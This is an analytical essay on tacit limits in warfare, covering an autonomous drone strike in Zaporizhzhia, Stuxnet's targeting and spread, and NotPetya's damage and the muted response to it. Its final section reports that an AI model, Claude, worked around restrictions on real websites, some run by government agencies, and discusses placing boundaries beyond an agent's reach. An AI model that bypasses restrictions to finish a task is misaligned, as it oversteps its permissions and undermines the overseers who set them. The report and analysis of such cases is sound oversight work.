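The software was looking for a propane tank, but the drone never reached one, so the software's choice of target is not quite what killed the three Ukrainians. With better steering, the drone might have set off the propane and killed more people. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. No human made the final choice of target, but a person had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city.

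### Breaking the law without crossing a tacit limit

In the radar example, a lawful attack broke a tacit limit. The strike in Zaporizhzhia looks like the reverse, an unlawful attack that broke no tacit limit. The law of war protects a petrol station unless it makes an effective contribution to military action, and nobody has reported that this one did. Attackers must also do what they can to verify a target, and once a drone has no link to its operator, nobody can check for people beside the pumps.

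But Russia had been bombing Ukrainian cities and energy supplies for years, and Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports, so neither government can have expected the other to avoid fuel targets. The strike was probably unlawful, but it did not break any limit the two sides were observing on the kinds of targets they attacked.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Courts applying international criminal law look for intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to face trial if the weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. Other lawyers reply that whoever launches the weapon remains responsible for what it does. The argument matters a great deal to courts, but less to an enemy government, which can hold the other state responsible without finding a guilty officer.

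When a weapon selects its targets by category, the enemy has more trouble judging whether the other state has abandoned a limit. Suppose both sides have been sparing a certain town, and a drone trained on propane tanks flies a little too far and hits one there. The government that sent it could truthfully say that nobody chose that tank, but it could say the same thing if it had sent the drone there on purpose. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link leave few operator logs or video recordings, which makes violations easier to deny. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was an exception, since investigators learned more from its memory than they would have from the fragments of an ordinary bomb, but its makers can easily encrypt the next one.

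In Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), security strategist Matthew Rosenquist argues that the gravest danger is a government that deliberately uses such weapons against civilians. Giving the software more political context would make no difference in that case, because it would already be doing what its owners wanted.

### Whether machine selection is a threshold of its own

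Many people who write about the two cases draw the line at a machine choosing its target, whatever it hits. In practice people hand over that choice a little at a time, so "no machine picks its own target" is a less clear tacit limit than it sounds, even though it rules out a whole category, as "no gas" does.

| What a person fixes | What the software picks | Where |
|---|---|---|
| A particular target on a screen | How to follow it for the last part of the flight | Common on both sides |
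| A petrol station | A propane tank | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
| An area | Anything it finds there | Near Bakhmut, 2024 |

A rule against any onboard recognition would be clear, but both armies started using it long ago. The remaining possible limits are matters of degree, like the different amounts that "some gas" could mean.

The enemy also can't see which row of the table a drone belongs to, so the line is not salient in Kilgour and Zagare's sense. Ukraine's test stayed out of the news for two years, so it cannot have changed what Russia expected of Ukraine unless Russian intelligence learned of it. Ukraine says Russia began its own tests in Zaporizhzhia in May 2026, a month before New Scientist's report, so the report did not prompt them. The two armies seem to have begun testing independently, probably because jamming makes drones that need a radio link unreliable.

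Small Wars Journal raises the same concern as Altmann and Sauer about opposing swarms, and adds that one side's swarms would push others to automate their defences. Neither case tests this prediction, because the drones targeted soldiers and fuel tanks rather than machines built to react to drones.

### Stuxnet

In June 2010 a Belarusian security company looked into faults on a customer's computers in Iran and found Stuxnet, a program that copied itself from one Windows computer to another. It was fairly indiscriminate in how it chose computers to copy itself to, but it did physical damage only where it found particular equipment.

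*W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, a study by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) for the security company Symantec, concludes that Stuxnet was written mainly to attack one industrial control system or a set of similar ones. It reprogrammed the small computers that run machinery and hid the changes from the operators. IT Pro's *Researchers make Stuxnet breakthrough* adds that Stuxnet looked for specific models of frequency converter, a device that controls the speed of a motor. One model came from Finland and the other from Tehran. Few factories outside Iran can have used the second, so checking for the equipment also served to select targets by country. The code contained no information about Iran's nuclear programme, but its makers knew about the programme and found a technical description of the target that fitted almost nothing else.

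Stuxnet's target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The attackers reached it by first infecting five organisations with a presence in Iran; these infections took place between June 2009 and May 2010. Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* traces about 12,000 infections to those five. MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) reports that by the end of September 2010 Stuxnet was on more than 100,000 computers, over 60,000 of them in Iran. Roughly 40% of the known infections were therefore in other countries.

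Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* attributes all 100,000 infections to ten original ones. Symantec's samples cover only 12,000 of them, so the larger claim is an extrapolation. Even 12,000 infections would average 1,200 per starting point. Stuxnet's developers had tried to contain it by allowing an infected memory stick to pass the code to only three computers and setting a date in June 2012 when the code would stop spreading. These limits slowed Stuxnet but did not keep it in Iran.

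The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at Natanz. Nobody has reported similar damage anywhere else. The American oil company Chevron later said that it had found Stuxnet in its network and that the software had done no harm.

This is good evidence that software without political understanding can keep to a narrow limit on targets, but the limit worked because the target was technically unusual. A hospital's computers often look just like an army's, and in those cases software can't use technical features to tell them apart.

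Stuxnet's escape exposed the operation but did not start a war. Iran's president admitted in November 2010 that a limited number of centrifuges had had problems. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet, but neither government has formally acknowledged it. American prosecutors later charged Iranians with disrupting the websites of American banks between 2011 and 2013, and those attacks may have been retaliation in kind. The silence about Stuxnet resembles the handling of the Soviet pilots in Korea, though Iran may have lacked proof or preferred not to reveal how much it had lost. The sabotage of a nuclear plant in peacetime was deliberate, and it was far more serious than the stray infections.

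### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 attackers released NotPetya through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies used to file Ukrainian taxes. Any company that used the program could be among the first victims. Inside a company's network, the code spread by itself and made computers unusable, without checking which country they were in or what they were used for. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the data back.

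ESET, a Slovak security company, found that the attackers' earlier break-in to M.E.Doc had given them the official registration number of each organisation that used it. They could have told a Ukrainian ministry from a foreign shipping line before they released anything, but nothing about who was hit suggests that they used this information to spare anyone.

NotPetya could spread from a multinational company's one office in Ukraine to its computers all over the world. Microsoft soon recorded infections in 64 other countries. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Merck, an American drug company, put its losses at about $870 million, FedEx at about $400 million and Maersk at up to $300 million. American officials estimated the total at $10 billion. NotPetya also disrupted hospitals in Pennsylvania and struck Rosneft, an oil company controlled by the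 Russian state. If Russia was responsible, as Western governments later concluded, the attackers either could not control where the code went or did not care much.

Nobody outside Russia knows whether the attackers wanted to cause damage abroad, but they had every reason to expect it. If 1,000 companies in Ukraine caught the code, and each had only a 1% chance of passing it to an office abroad, the chance of the code staying in Ukraine would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. A side that releases a weapon almost certain to cross a border has a weak claim to be forgiven, even if it would have preferred the weapon to stop there.

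### Ten billion dollars of damage and no military reply

NATO had declared in 2014 that a cyberattack could lead its members to invoke Article 5, and Stoltenberg repeated this the day after NotPetya appeared. No member invoked it. In February 2018, more than seven months after the attack, Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military. The United States imposed sanctions the next month. In 2020 it charged six Russian officers, and the European Union also imposed sanctions. Russia denied responsibility.

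Slow attribution explains the delay but not the choice of response, because the governments did not use force even once they were sure. It probably mattered more that nobody is known to have died and that Ukraine was the main target. The survey by Kreps and Schneider suggests that people may also see code as different in kind from bombs. NotPetya fits their finding but can't confirm it, because the attack differed from a bombing raid in its casualties as well as its weapon.

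When a Russian missile landed in a Polish field in July 2026, NATO's members met about it within two weeks, though it had killed nobody. NotPetya did vastly more damage to companies in NATO countries and led to a set of public statements the following year. By 2026 Russia had been fighting a full-scale war on NATO's border for four years, so governments were more alert. But the type of weapon seems to have mattered too, because a missile landing in a field also leaves governments wondering where the next one will land.

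NATO has never said how harmful a cyberattack must be to count as an armed attack. The vagueness may deter Russia from testing the limit, but every attack that passes without a military reply gives Russia a better idea of where the limit is. After NotPetya, it could reasonably conclude that $10 billion of damage without deaths was below the limit. Merck's insurers, however, argued that the attack was warlike and therefore excluded from the company's policies, and they refused to pay for its losses. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023.

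States may now observe a tacit limit, answering code that destroys data but kills nobody with sanctions and criminal charges rather than missiles. This makes accidents with code less dangerous, but it also makes deliberate attacks less risky for the attacker. It is hard to say how Russia has used that freedom. When Russian hackers disabled a satellite network at the start of the invasion in February 2022, the attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The spillover was much smaller than in 2017, perhaps because the attackers were more careful or chose a narrower target.

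### Claude on real websites

Stuxnet and NotPetya could only run the checks their programmers had written. Newer AI agents can look for another route when they are blocked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects, and it notified every agency involved.

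This is only indirect evidence about weapons. A drone that matches camera images to propane tanks cannot reason about a restriction or look for a way past it. The websites were not part of a conflict, and nobody was likely to read Claude's actions as a hostile state's decision. Claude ran into actual barriers, so the cases don't show whether it would have noticed a limit that nobody had stated. They also don't provide an accident rate, because Anthropic described failures it had found, not a random sample of Claude's work.

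The cases would matter more if an army let a general-purpose agent plan attacks or direct other machines. A geofence is reliable partly because the autopilot cannot treat it as an obstacle to the mission. An agent might treat it as one, so the boundary would have to sit in a separate system that the agent could not change. Anthropic took a similar precaution after its own cases by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This precaution works whether or not the model respects the restriction.
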